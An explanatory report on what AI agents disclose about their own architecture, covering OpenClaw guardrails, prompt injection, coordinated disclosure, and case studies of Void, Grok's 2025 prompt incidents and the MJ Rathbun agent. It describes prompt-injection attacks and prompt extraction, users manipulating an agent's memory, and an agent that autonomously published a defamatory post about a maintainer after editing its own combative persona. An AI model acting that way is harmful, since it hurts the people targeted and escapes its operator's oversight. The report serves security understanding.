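# Security disclosure when AI agents write publicly about their own architecture

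## What an agent can reveal about itself, and the existing rules for disclosing flaws

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. Since 2025, people have given some agents blogs, social media accounts and mailboxes, and the agents often use them to write about how they are built, including their instructions, the files they keep, the limits on what they may do, and sometimes where those limits fail. This writing can help an attacker choose a target, but it can also help a researcher or the person who runs the agent find and correct a mistake.

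Computer security has long-standing customs for deciding when to publish a weakness and when to hold it back, but they developed around software that did not write publicly about itself.

### The parts of a publishing agent

An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and answers for what it does. The operator picks a model, the program that generates the text, which a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI usually runs on its own servers. The model stores nothing between calls. Whatever distinguishes an agent from others on the same model comes from the framework, the software that connects the model to its tools, memory and schedule. The best-known framework is OpenClaw, which is free and first appeared in November 2025.

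*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens when an event, such as a message or a timer going off, reaches such an agent. The framework combines the agent's persona, relevant memories, the recent conversation and descriptions of the available tools into a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. The model then returns either finished text or a request to use a tool, for example to search the web, write a file, send an email, run a command or publish a blog post. The framework carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again, until the task is complete or the agent reaches its step limit.

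In OpenClaw, the operator shapes all this through plain-text configuration files kept in one workspace. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona, tone and boundaries, IDENTITY.md a name and an emoji, and USER.md what the agent should know about the person it works for. Another file stores long-term memory, and a dated log records each day. The workspace also holds skills, which are written descriptions of how to do a task with the available tools. The developers advise treating the whole collection as sensitive: "Keep it private and treat it as memory."

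Settings, transcripts and credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that open the agent's accounts) are stored elsewhere on the machine, and the developers warn operators not to copy them into workspace backups. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed an early 2026 version of OpenClaw on a virtual machine and compared the disk before and after each action. They found that the transcripts were the richest record, with conversations, traces of the model's reasoning and tool calls in one place. Transcripts can also contain secrets that a user pasted into a chat, according to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*.

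The schedule lets an agent post without anyone asking. By default, a new OpenClaw installation checks every 30 minutes whether there is anything to do. The checklist for those checks used to be a separate text file, but the developers retired it and moved its contents into ordinary scheduled jobs, as OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* documents. They also merged a separate file of notes about tools into AGENTS.md. So an accurate post from early 2026 about an agent's files may be out of date by the end of the year.

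An agent needs no special ability to describe any of this, because the framework puts the instructions into the text that the model works from. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes the persona file as "already there when it starts thinking". OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* describes the workspace as "not a hard sandbox", so the agent can also use its tools to open files elsewhere on the machine unless the operator turns on isolation. An operator assessing what an agent might reveal has to include everything it can read.

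### Instructed and enforced guardrails

A guardrail is any limit on what an agent does. The template in OpenClaw's *Default AGENTS.md* contains a few that bear directly on publishing. One is a rule against repeating secrets in shared chats unless the user explicitly asks. Another restricts private data and internal notes to the people or services the user requested. These are instructed guardrails, which exist only as text the model should follow, and nothing stops the agent if the model ignores it. Pirch and colleagues likewise write that the configuration files of all the agents they studied steer the model's output, and that later text can override them.

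An enforced guardrail is one that software or permissions impose whatever the model decides. If a mail tool accepts only three addresses, it can't send a message to a fourth, even if someone persuades the model to try. OpenClaw's *Security* similarly describes rules in the prompt as "soft guidance" and attributes "hard enforcement" to tool restrictions, approval steps, isolation and lists of permitted senders.

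*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) provides field evidence for the difference. It tracked six changes to the instructions on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, over 40 days. Rate limits and content filters changed behaviour at once. The agents ignored advice such as staying on topic until it became an explicit step in their checklist. A checklist step is still only text, so instructed guardrails do work some of the time, and apparently better when they are concrete, but nothing guarantees that agents will follow them.

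Enforced guardrails can also fail. An advisory in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a check in OpenClaw that should have kept the model from rewriting sensitive settings. The developers maintained the list of protected settings by hand, and it became incomplete as the software gained new settings. Another guardrail, sandboxing, which confines an agent's commands to a sealed-off area, is off unless the operator turns it on. In the default setup for a single trusted user, the agent also runs commands on its host machine without asking for approval, which the developers say is intentional.

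OpenClaw enforces some limits on what leaves the machine. It redacts recognisable secrets from logs and strips stray internal markup from replies before delivering them. Neither measure would catch a security weakness described in plain English. To prevent that kind of disclosure, the operator has to rely on the model's discretion or read the post before it is published.

### Five kinds of detail

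An agent might reveal five kinds of information about itself, which vary greatly in how useful they are to an attacker. The example sentences below are from a fictional agent that writes a blog for a small bookshop.

| Kind | What it covers | From the bookshop's blog |
|---|---|---|
| General design | The model, the framework, the loop and the broad division of labour | "I am a language model on a timer: every half hour I read my notes and decide whether the shop has any news." |
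| File layout | Which files exist, what each holds and where they sit | "My character is in one file and my diary in another, and the shop's order book is in the folder next door." |
| Guardrails | Limits on the agent, instructed or enforced | "I answer customers, but the mail program will not let me write to anyone who has not written first." |
| Known gaps | Weaknesses that the agent or its operator knows about and has not fixed | "Nobody screens the book reviews I download before I read them, and we keep meaning to do something about that." |
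| Credentials or addresses | Passwords, keys and tokens, and the private addresses of machines or accounts | "The newsletter password is still the shop's name and the year it opened." |

The useful measure of a publication is how much information an attacker gains from it beyond what was already public or easy to find out. A description of general design often adds almost nothing. Anyone can read OpenClaw's source code, and Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the code and the default configuration, including log locations and tool names. A post about the standard file layout would give that attacker nothing new, since the developers document the layout and Gruber and Hilgert have published a map of it.

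An agent reveals more when it describes how its setup differs from the default. An attacker can look up that sandboxing in OpenClaw is optional, but not whether the bookshop's owner switched it on, unless the agent mentions it in passing on the blog.

Revealing known security gaps helps an attacker even more, because the attacker no longer has to search for them. A working credential may make any other work unnecessary, but it is the only item on the list that an operator can often replace in minutes.

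These kinds can overlap. "The only thing that stops me emailing strangers is a line in my instructions" both describes a guardrail and reveals a gap. It seems safest to treat such a statement as the more sensitive of the two kinds.

### Prompt injection and reconnaissance

Prompt injection is text that someone places where a model will read it, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. It is possible because the operator's instructions and a stranger's web page reach the model in one stream; all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined mixed trusted and untrusted material in this way. The attacker needs no account and no conversation with the agent, since an email or a document can carry the text. Success depends heavily on the model and on the attacker's patience. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks, in which success rates ranged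 from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the rate of harmful actions alone could well have been higher. *Prompt injection* also cites published success rates above 80% against state-of-the-art defences once a human attacker adapts to them. Adapting means learning how the defence behaves, which could take less time with a public description of the agent's guardrails.

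Reconnaissance is the gathering of information about a target before an attack. Much of it is legal reading of material such as manuals, job adverts and old forum posts. An attacker can also question an agent directly, and OpenClaw's developers warn that people who message an agent may "probe for infrastructure details". If the agent has already published those details on a blog, the attacker can read them without asking. The operator then gets no odd message that might have served as a warning, because the attacker looks like any other reader. The attacker can also read many agents' posts and pick the agent with the weakest setup.

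### Coordinated disclosure

The usual way to handle a flaw in someone else's software is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after a fix or an agreed date.

1. A finder, typically an outside researcher, discovers a flaw and confirms that it is real.
2. The finder sends a private report to whoever can fix it, which means the vendor or the maintainers of an open-source project. If nobody answers, a go-between such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can step in.
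3. The maintainers reproduce the problem, then write and test a fix.
4. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it private in the meantime. This is the embargo, and it overlaps with the work on the fix.
5. The maintainers release the fix with a public advisory, usually under a CVE number, which is an entry in the international catalogue of known flaws. The finder is then free to publish the details.

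Disclosure typically ends with an advisory like the OSV one on OpenClaw's settings check, which gives the cause, the possible consequences and the affected versions so that operators can decide whether to update. Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 CVEs for OpenClaw since its release, five of them critical.

Disclosure deadlines exist because a vendor without one may never fix the flaw. Project Zero, Google's team of bug hunters, has the best-known deadline. It gives vendors 90 days from the report to fix a flaw, and waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details if they fix it in time. The 90 days drop to 7 when attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center customarily allows 45 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, allows 120. None of these deadlines is legally binding. The European Union's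 Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, sets legal deadlines for reporting that apply from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw has 24 hours to warn the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. These notices go to officials and do not require the manufacturer to publish the technical details.

The routine is a compromise in an older dispute over whether to publish security flaws. The case for openness goes back at least to the locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs, who picked famous locks in public in 1851. When people complained that this would help burglars, Hobbs replied that "Rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than he could teach them, according to the encyclopedia article *Security through obscurity*. In the 1990s, subscribers to the Bugtraq mailing list practiced full disclosure, posting all the details of software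 flaws, often because vendors had failed to act on private reports. Bellovin and Bush, two network researchers, later argued in a draft for the internet's standards body that hiding a flaw makes it less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited, and that open discussion has historically produced better systems.

The case for secrecy also has some merit. A post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, argues that obscurity works in many cases, and that people who publish flaws and attack code to force a fix often hurt the public they mean to defend. But it comes close to Bellovin and Bush's position in concluding that vendors and operators should not depend on secrecy as their primary protection, and that a well-designed system has enough layers to tolerate a publicly known flaw. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise that keeps a flaw secret for a while and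 then publishes it. NHS England and the UK's Government Digital Service have since taken up the same argument about public source code.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Most of these arguments go back to *La cryptographie militaire*, an article that the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published in January 1883. It set six requirements for a cipher that an army could use over a long period. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without inconvenience.

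By "secrecy" Kerckhoffs meant hiding the tables, code books and machines. Many officers need these, and the enemy may capture a set in any battle, so only commanders-in-chief can safely use a cipher that depends on hiding them. The key is different because the third requirement is that correspondents can remember it without notes and change it at will. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, derives a general rule from the two requirements. A system should have as few secrets as possible, and each should be easy to replace, because any secret is a potential source of breakage.

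The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has extended the idea from ciphers to servers. Its *Guide to General Server Security* (Scarfone, Jansen and Tracy, 2008) states, "System security should not depend on the secrecy of the implementation or its components."

Kerckhoffs's principle requires designers to assume that the enemy has the plans and to build a system that stays secure anyway. It does not require anyone to publish the plans. A designer can follow the principle and still keep them private because doing so slows attackers down. A system with a known gap does not meet the requirement, and its safety depends on attackers not knowing about the gap until it is closed.

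Kerckhoffs published a weakness in a somewhat similar situation. Professors were recommending wartime ciphers that he estimated a moderately experienced codebreaker could crack in under an hour. He wrote that he did not think it made him a bad citizen to expose a weakness that foreign enemies could one day exploit all too easily. His remedy, though, was to replace the ciphers, which an army could do in peacetime.

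For agents, Kerckhoffs's principle works fairly well for the most and least sensitive of the five kinds of detail. Credentials are the keys, and nobody should publish them. General design and standard file layout are the system, and an operator should assume that attackers know both. Guardrails are harder to classify. A well-built enforced guardrail meets the principle, since knowing that the mail tool accepts only three addresses does not let an attacker add another. An instructed guardrail may well not meet it, because its exact wording can help someone persuade the model to ignore it.

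### When the finder is the flawed system

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the finder is outside the flawed system and that the system takes no part in the discussion. If the bookshop's agent notices that nothing screens the reviews it downloads, the agent is both the finder and the system that an attacker with that knowledge would exploit.

A human researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor instead of blogging about it. For an agent, emailing its operator and posting publicly are two tool calls in the same loop, and often only an instruction keeps it from publishing what it should report privately. It is also unclear who should receive the report. OpenClaw's developers close reports without action if they show only a prompt injection, with no bypass of a login, a policy or a sandbox. This is reasonable from their position, since they have never presented the prompt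 as a security boundary. But many of the flaws an agent could discover in itself are of this sort: a vague instruction, or a protection that the operator never switched on. No vendor will issue a fix for them, and no CVE or advisory will follow. The agent can report them only to its operator, who may be a hobbyist who has never heard of a 90-day disclosure deadline.

A researcher under embargo keeps the secret somewhere the flaw does not affect, but an agent keeps it in its memory files, which the framework can load into the same text the agent uses to answer messages and draft its next post. If the flaw is that outsiders can talk the agent into revealing things, the embargo depends on the agent's flawed ability to keep secrets.

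When an agent reports a flaw in itself, the operator also loses the independence of an outside finder. An outside researcher can refuse a vendor's request for silence and is not subject to instructions a third party has hidden in the agent's context. An attacker may already have steered the agent, so the operator has to check whether the flaw exists, whether the report leaves something out, and whether someone else prompted it. Outsiders could help with these checks if the agent published the report, but attackers would see it at least as soon.

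## Void: an agent whose design and code are public on purpose

Void is an AI agent that posts publicly on Bluesky, a social network. Cameron Pfiffer, an economist, runs it as a personal project, though he works for Letta, the company that makes Void's framework. By January 2026, Void had about 1,800 followers and 38,000 posts, according to his blog post *ATProtocol is good infrastructure for AI collective intelligence* (Cameron, 2026).

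Void's setup is public by choice, unlike that of the fictional bookshop's agent, which revealed its setup by accident. Void has blogged about its architecture several times, at least once at Cameron's request. Cameron has also put Void's source code, instructions and copies of its memory in a public repository. In a post pinned to its Bluesky profile, Void explains that public code "allows for independent verification of my operational protocols". Cameron expects large networks of AI agents to exist one day and wants them to operate in the open. He treats transparency as necessary for safety, but warns that "you can't build safety with it alone".

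### What Void's posts disclose

Void gives the fullest description in *The Architecture of a Social Agent*. The paper identifies the model as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and describes the memory. Core memory is a set of text blocks that the framework includes in every call to the model, among them Void's persona and its protocols (the rules it follows). Recall memory is a searchable record of past conversations. Archival memory holds long-term notes, which the model searches by meaning. Notes about individual people are in separate blocks that the software can attach and detach.

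Void runs on a timer and when somebody mentions or replies to it. In *Technical Analysis of the Void Entity*, Void describes a "synthesis and reflection" cycle in which it reviews recent conversations, updates its memory blocks and looks for faults in its own behaviour. Its tools let it read feeds, search the web, publish blog posts, edit its memory and stop itself.

Void has also published an audit of its own weaknesses, apparently in October 2025 and at a user's request. *Red Team Analysis of an Evolving Digital Entity* lists four risks: false information entering Void's memory, ambiguous requests that lead it to break its own rules, floods of resource-intensive requests, and people impersonating its administrator. Almost any agent that talks to strangers faces all four, so an attacker learns very little from the list alone.

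| Kind of detail | In Void's posts | Added by the repository |
|---|---|---|
| General design | Model, framework, memory layers, timer | The code that connects them |
| File layout | Names of a few memory blocks | A guide to the code, and the labels of all the loaded memory blocks |
| Guardrails | Changes to persona and protocols need the administrator's approval | The wording of the instructions, and software limits such as a lower reply rate for chosen accounts |
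| Known gaps | The four general risks | A log of failing tools, and a flaw in how the software summarised old conversations |
| Credentials or addresses | None | Dummy values where keys and passwords go |

### The public repository

The repository's README, titled *void* and marked as Void's own work, is a manual for running a copy of the agent. It explains what each part of the code does, how often the software checks for messages and what happens when something fails. The example settings contain dummy values for the Letta key and the social media passwords, which each operator replaces with real ones in a local copy. *Void* (Void, 2025), an older self-description in the repository, presents the code as "a subject for study and analysis".

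The exported agent file is more unusual because it contains the agent's instructions and memory as well as its settings. A version from 7 August 2025 includes Void's base instructions (the standing text at the start of its system prompt), fifteen blocks of general memory, and more than thirty blocks about accounts on X, where Void also posted.

Some of the harm from publishing that file falls on other people. Under its persona block, Void must show users the notes it keeps on them and refuse requests for anyone else's, but anyone could read such notes in the exported file. Many were empty or trivial, but some recorded people's politics or Void's suspicions about them. Another line has Void refuse one named person's attempts to change its personality without letting that person know, though the person could have found this out by opening the file.

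Void also writes its memories, reasoning traces and tool calls to public records while it runs. In *My first self-modifying social agent*, Cameron (2026) says tool calls are arguably the most important of these to monitor because they are the actions the agent takes. The volume of posts makes monitoring difficult. He estimates that a human can read every post from ten agents, but Void alone wrote 38,000 posts in about seven months, or roughly 180 a day.

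### Who used the published material

Some evidence suggests that outsiders used this material, mostly to learn from the design. The clearest case is *Void's Memory System Analysis*, which is in the repository of phi, another Bluesky agent. It quotes Void's code and traces what happens when a message arrives. Void lists every account in the thread, finds or creates a memory block for each, attaches those blocks while the model works, and detaches them afterwards. The analysis compares this with phi's simpler design, which always keeps all memories searchable.

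According to the analysis, Void's design keeps notes about one user out of conversations with another, but blocks could stay attached after an error. The August file gives this concern some support, because all the blocks about X accounts were loaded at once. It does not show whether an error caused this or Cameron intended it.

Other people contributed through conversation. Void's paper *The Development of Self-Correction and Adversarial Simulation Protocols* credits a user with the idea that Void should practise against an imaginary attacker. Another, *A Tale of Two Architectures*, compares Void's memory with a system that an outside developer had described to Void. Somebody else explained to Void which posts its software passes to the model, and Void saved the explanation. That person may have learned this from the public code or in some other way. Central, another of Cameron's agents,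 built a tool for reading Void's public records, but Central can hardly count as an independent reviewer.

None of these exchanges tested whether Void follows its protocols, which is the check suggested in the pinned post. The source code isn't enough for that test, because the protocols are text in Void's memory. The exported file contains them as they stood on the day of the export, but an outsider can't confirm that the running agent still has the same text. A reviewer could get closest by comparing the published rules with the public record of tool calls.

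### Bugs and manipulation

The README describes one bug with clear security implications. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the software uses a model to summarise it. The summariser could treat old memories that Void had looked up as current instructions, which then steered new replies. The fix is an optional prompt that tells the summariser to handle those memories differently, so it depends on the model following that instruction. The README presents the flaw together with the fix, much as an advisory does at the end of coordinated disclosure.

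The August file also records ordinary faults. Void's tools for keeping notes on users had been failing for days, and a single request had produced several copies of a blog post.

People tried to manipulate Void. Its persona block includes a warning that users regularly try to change its personality. Its notes mention two X accounts that asked for administrator privileges and offered to "set me free". They also describe a Bluesky user who, according to Cameron, was filling Void's memory with pseudo-spiritual material. This was the first risk in the October audit, and it had already happened by August. In a post about practising against an imaginary attacker, apparently from July 2025, Void refers to earlier incidents in which Cameron had to step in.

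These records do not link any of the attempts to the published code. The people involved only needed to reply to a public account, which they could have done even if Cameron had kept the whole design private.

### How accurate Void's account is

Void's posts describe its broad design correctly. The architecture post follows the base instructions closely, even repeating their description of archival memory as "infinite", although every database has a limit. Cameron confirms that the model is Gemini 2.5 Pro. The README gives a different default model for new agents, so someone who read only the code could have named the wrong model.

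The posts are less reliable on details that matter for security. Void wrote in the architecture post that it can change its persona and protocols with the administrator's approval. In the August file, the persona block was read-only, which is an enforced restriction. The protocols block had no such setting, and it contained several "directives" that Void attributed to people other than Cameron. Cameron may have approved them, and he may have changed the settings before Void wrote the post. If the settings were the same, the persona block was better protected than the post suggests, and the protocols block was less protected.

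The README lists three core memory blocks, and the phi analysis repeats that number. The August file had fifteen general blocks, including only two of the README's three. The analysis is undated, so three may have been correct when it was written. A reviewer who relied on that number in August would have missed the protocols block, which held most of Void's rules.

Void also describes defences it has no means of building. In the audit, it promised to limit how many requests each user could make and to require cryptographic signatures on the administrator's commands. Void could add these rules to its memory only as instructed guardrails. The README documents a lower reply rate for chosen accounts but lists no tool for checking signatures. In August, Void had noted a plan to monitor itself continuously for unauthorised changes, although, according to its base instructions, it runs only in short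 bursts.

Some errors are omissions. Void's *My Capabilities*, apparently from 5 August 2025, gives a confident overview of its memory tools, but Void's fault log records failures in some of those tools from the same day.

Published instructions can mislead too. A reviewer who read only Void's base instructions, which tell it never to admit to being an AI and to pass as a real person, would wrongly conclude that it deceives everyone it talks to. The persona block overrides all other instructions and describes Void as a digital entity, and Cameron lists openness about being an agent among the norms he wants to set. Underwood (2026), in *The marionette theater of AI*, finds Void "very candidly nonhuman". Even so, Cameron reports that some people have argued with Void without realising what it was.

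Human operators also make mistakes about their agents. In his January 2026 essay, Cameron twice dates Void to early 2024, but he also calls it an experiment he has been actively developing since June 2025 and says he has worked with social agents for about seven months.

When Void describes its memory blocks, it paraphrases text it can read. It has much weaker grounds for claims about what happens inside the language model it runs on. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and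 asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. Both experiments used models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

These results are a reason to be careful with Void's published reasoning traces. Cameron values them as a way to understand how an agent reached a decision, but a trace may leave out what produced that decision. The tool calls are firmer evidence because they show what the agent asked the software to do.

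A false self-description can mislead an attacker, who might waste time on a weakness that does not exist or avoid a target because of a defence that was never built. But attackers can often test the description with little effort, especially when the agent answers strangers in public. A reviewer has a harder job because they need to know that every described protection is real, while an attacker needs only one of the described weaknesses to be real. If Cameron had believed that Void was checking signatures, he might not have addressed the risk of impersonation.

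For that reason, posts alone are a poor basis for a security review. If an agent publishes only its own description of itself, attackers get leads to test, but reviewers can't check the claims. Void's published files make most of the errors above visible.

### Why openness costs Void relatively little

Void works almost entirely in public. Its documented tools read posts and web pages but give it no access to a mailbox or its operator's documents. Someone who manipulates it might get it to publish something embarrassing, corrupt its memory or run up computing costs. These harms are real, and the people in its notes could lose privacy, but the attacker gains little of value.

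If a personal assistant that reads its owner's email and can spend money published its exact instructions and unresolved faults, as Void has, it would help an attacker reach private messages or a bank account. Void's design has been available to attackers from early on, as designers should assume under Kerckhoffs's principle, and there is no sign that they gained much from it. But Void has so little to steal that its case is weak evidence of what would happen to an assistant that published as much.

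## Grok and MJ Rathbun: published instructions that helped explain an agent's behaviour

Cameron published Void's instructions routinely. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the anonymous operator of an agent called MJ Rathbun published their systems' instructions only after the systems had written something harmful and people wanted to know why. These cases are a better test than Void's of what outsiders can learn from an agent's instructions, because each has a specific event to explain and an official account to check.

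### Grok in May 2025

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. It replies publicly when a user tags it on Musk's social network, X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are being exterminated, in unrelated conversations. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), one of those conversations began when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics.

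Grok's own explanation was that it had been instructed to treat the "white genocide" story as true and to reflect that view even in answers to unrelated questions. The article *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* quotes this explanation but warns that Grok is not a reliable source, since language models are known to make things up.

On 16 May, xAI confirmed part of Grok's account. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, the company said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI released neither the altered text nor the name of the person responsible. Grok had correctly identified its prompt as the cause, but its version of the wording remains unconfirmed. It may have copied the instruction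 from its prompt, as Void does when it describes its memory blocks, or guessed at an instruction that would fit the odd replies people were asking about.

xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. This time the company promised more than a correction. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every alteration. It would also add checks, because whoever edited the prompt had got around the existing review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

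The prompts that xAI then published told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or the media. Grok had also been questioning the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had not clarified whether the 14 May change was behind those comments. The published prompt let readers see another possible cause, but they could not tell which was responsible without the text that was running on 14 May.

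### Grok in July 2025

The July incident was a harder test because the prompts were already public. On 6 July, xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted a series of antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". GitHub dates every change, so within hours journalists and users could point to a two-day-old line that looked like the cause, and xAI removed it.

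Four days later the company gave a different explanation. It said an update on the night of 7 July had accidentally added a set of discarded instructions to the text the bot received, where they stayed for 16 hours. The instructions included lines telling Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct and to match the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said it had identified these lines by experimenting with the instructions.

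If that account is right, outsiders had blamed the wrong line, or at least an incomplete set of lines. They could hardly have identified the cause from the file on GitHub, which did not contain everything that reached the model. Anyone with access to the same model could have run the published prompt with and without the suspicious line, but both runs would have lacked the discarded instructions and the posts that Grok was reading on X.

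The public file was still useful for judging xAI's account, because it showed that the company had deliberately pushed Grok towards politically incorrect claims the day before it did something similar by accident. A reader who had only the July apology could have thought the whole episode was a software fault.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. The project had received many poor AI-written contributions, and it now required any new code to have a human behind it who could show that they understood it. In February 2026 MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent with its own blog, submitted a change to speed up the library, and Shambaugh closed the request under that policy.

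The agent responded on 11 February with a 1,100-word post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Shambaugh (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent used his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. It attributed the rejection to insecurity and prejudice. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog.

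Nobody knew who ran the agent. In a second post, Shambaugh suggested that a person might have told it to write the attack, or put a rule in its persona file to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Alternatively, he wrote, the behaviour might have come from a fairly harmless persona, perhaps OpenClaw's default text plus a line about being a scientific coding specialist. An agent that saw itself that way could have treated the rejection as an attack on its identity. He added that OpenClaw agents can edit their own persona files, so the text might have changed without anyone intending it.

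The public evidence did not settle which of these possibilities was right. Shambaugh, with help from a reader named Robert Lehmann, collected the agent's activity on GitHub and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack 8 hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, but the activity does not show what someone might have told the agent before the run began. The agent's own account did not settle the question either. In a GitHub comment, the agent wrote that its operator had since told it not to waste effort arguing with maintainers, but it also appeared to name itself as that operator.

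Shambaugh therefore asked the owner to share the persona file's history, anonymously if they preferred. Daniel Feenberg, a reader, made the same point in a comment under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026): "We don't know it is 'autonomous' unless we see the prompt."

### What the operator released

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator rotated between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything it did. Scheduled jobs had it look for projects, write code and submit changes. The operator mostly sent short messages such as "Respond how you want", and claimed not to have started the attack or read it before publication. When the agent reported the criticism it was getting,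 the operator says they told it only to act more professionally. The agent stayed online for six days after the post.

The operator also released the persona file, which outsiders could compare with the default. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, a study of how an agent's persona, model and guardrails affect what it posts, prints most of OpenClaw's template. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) and The Decoder together allow this comparison:

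| Subject | OpenClaw's default | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone." | "You're important", and a "scientific programming God" |
| Disagreement | The agent may disagree and have preferences | "Don't stand down. If you're right, you're right!" |
| Public actions | Be careful with emails, tweets and anything public | Nothing |
| Attitude to people | Remember that you are a guest in someone's life | Don't let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you" |
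| Limits | A section headed "Boundaries" | "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." |

The file contains no order to retaliate, so if it is genuine, one version of the theory that a human directed the attack is wrong. It also differs from the near-default persona Shambaugh had imagined, because someone or something had made the agent more combative and removed the one line that urged care before posting in public. Shambaugh was most struck by how ordinary the text was, with none of the elaborate tricks people normally need to get a model to misbehave. He concluded that the file "was primed for drama", that the agent had probably researched and written the post on its own, and that the operator then let it keep running because they were interested in the result. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*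 (2026) reports that he put the chance that a human had been posing as an AI at 5%.

It was unclear from the file who had written the combative lines. The operator admitted not knowing when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech had appeared, and guessed that the file had gradually changed after the agent joined Moltbook. The file included an instruction to tell the user about any changes, but this safeguard relied on the agent following it. Either the operator chose the agent's temperament by writing those lines, or the agent wrote them and the operator's failure was to leave it unsupervised when it could rewrite its own character and publish to a blog.

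A dated history of the file would probably have answered this, but the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". That presumably also destroyed the agent's transcripts, which would have been the best evidence of which model wrote the attack and what it had read beforehand. This is a good reason to publish instructions as they change, as Cameron and xAI do, because an operator who waits for a scandal may have only the latest version left.

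### Responsibility, and the limits of a prompt as evidence

Shambaugh argues that how autonomous the agent was hardly matters, because the post shows either way that personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace. One of his readers disagreed, writing that who did it is very important, and that the AI community benefits when people can't tell users' deliberate misuse from a malfunction. Shambaugh is right about the harm to the target, which is the same whoever or whatever was responsible. But the reader has the better argument about what to do next. If a rogue employee at xAI changed the prompt, the company needs tighter control over who can edit it, whereas if a company policy produced the bad answers, the policy needs to change. Published instructions give outsiders some idea of which problem they are dealing with, which they need before they can press for either fix.

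The instructions don't describe the model's training, which determines how it acts on what it reads. Shambaugh notes that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an attack when a user asks for one on their websites. The same persona file might have produced a sulky comment from one model and an 1,100-word attack from another. Because the operator kept switching models and has not shown which one was active on 11 February, nobody can rerun the event to test this.

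As with Void, publication doesn't prove that a given text was in use at a given time. xAI's repository contains what the company chose to upload. Only an anonymous person with an interest in how the story came out has vouched for Rathbun's file. The file is so unflattering that this counts slightly in its favour, since someone inventing an excuse would probably have kept the line about being careful in public.

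### What AI companies publish

According to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, from May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies that had made their prompts public. Others may have done so since. Companies have not always managed to keep their prompts secret. Microsoft instructed its Bing chatbot to hide its internal alias, "Sydney", but users exposed the instruction through prompt injection.

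Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024. In 2025 the published text left out the instructions for tools such as web search, which most affect what a system can do. It also doesn't cover agents that other people build on Claude, because their operators write the prompts. xAI's repository had a similar gap in July 2025. The model company's publications would be of little use for investigating an agent like Rathbun, because an investigator would need the operator's files.

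### Whether a published prompt helps attackers

The security objection to publishing a prompt is that an attacker can read which requests the model should refuse, which tools it has and how the operator worded each limit, and can plan ways around those limits.

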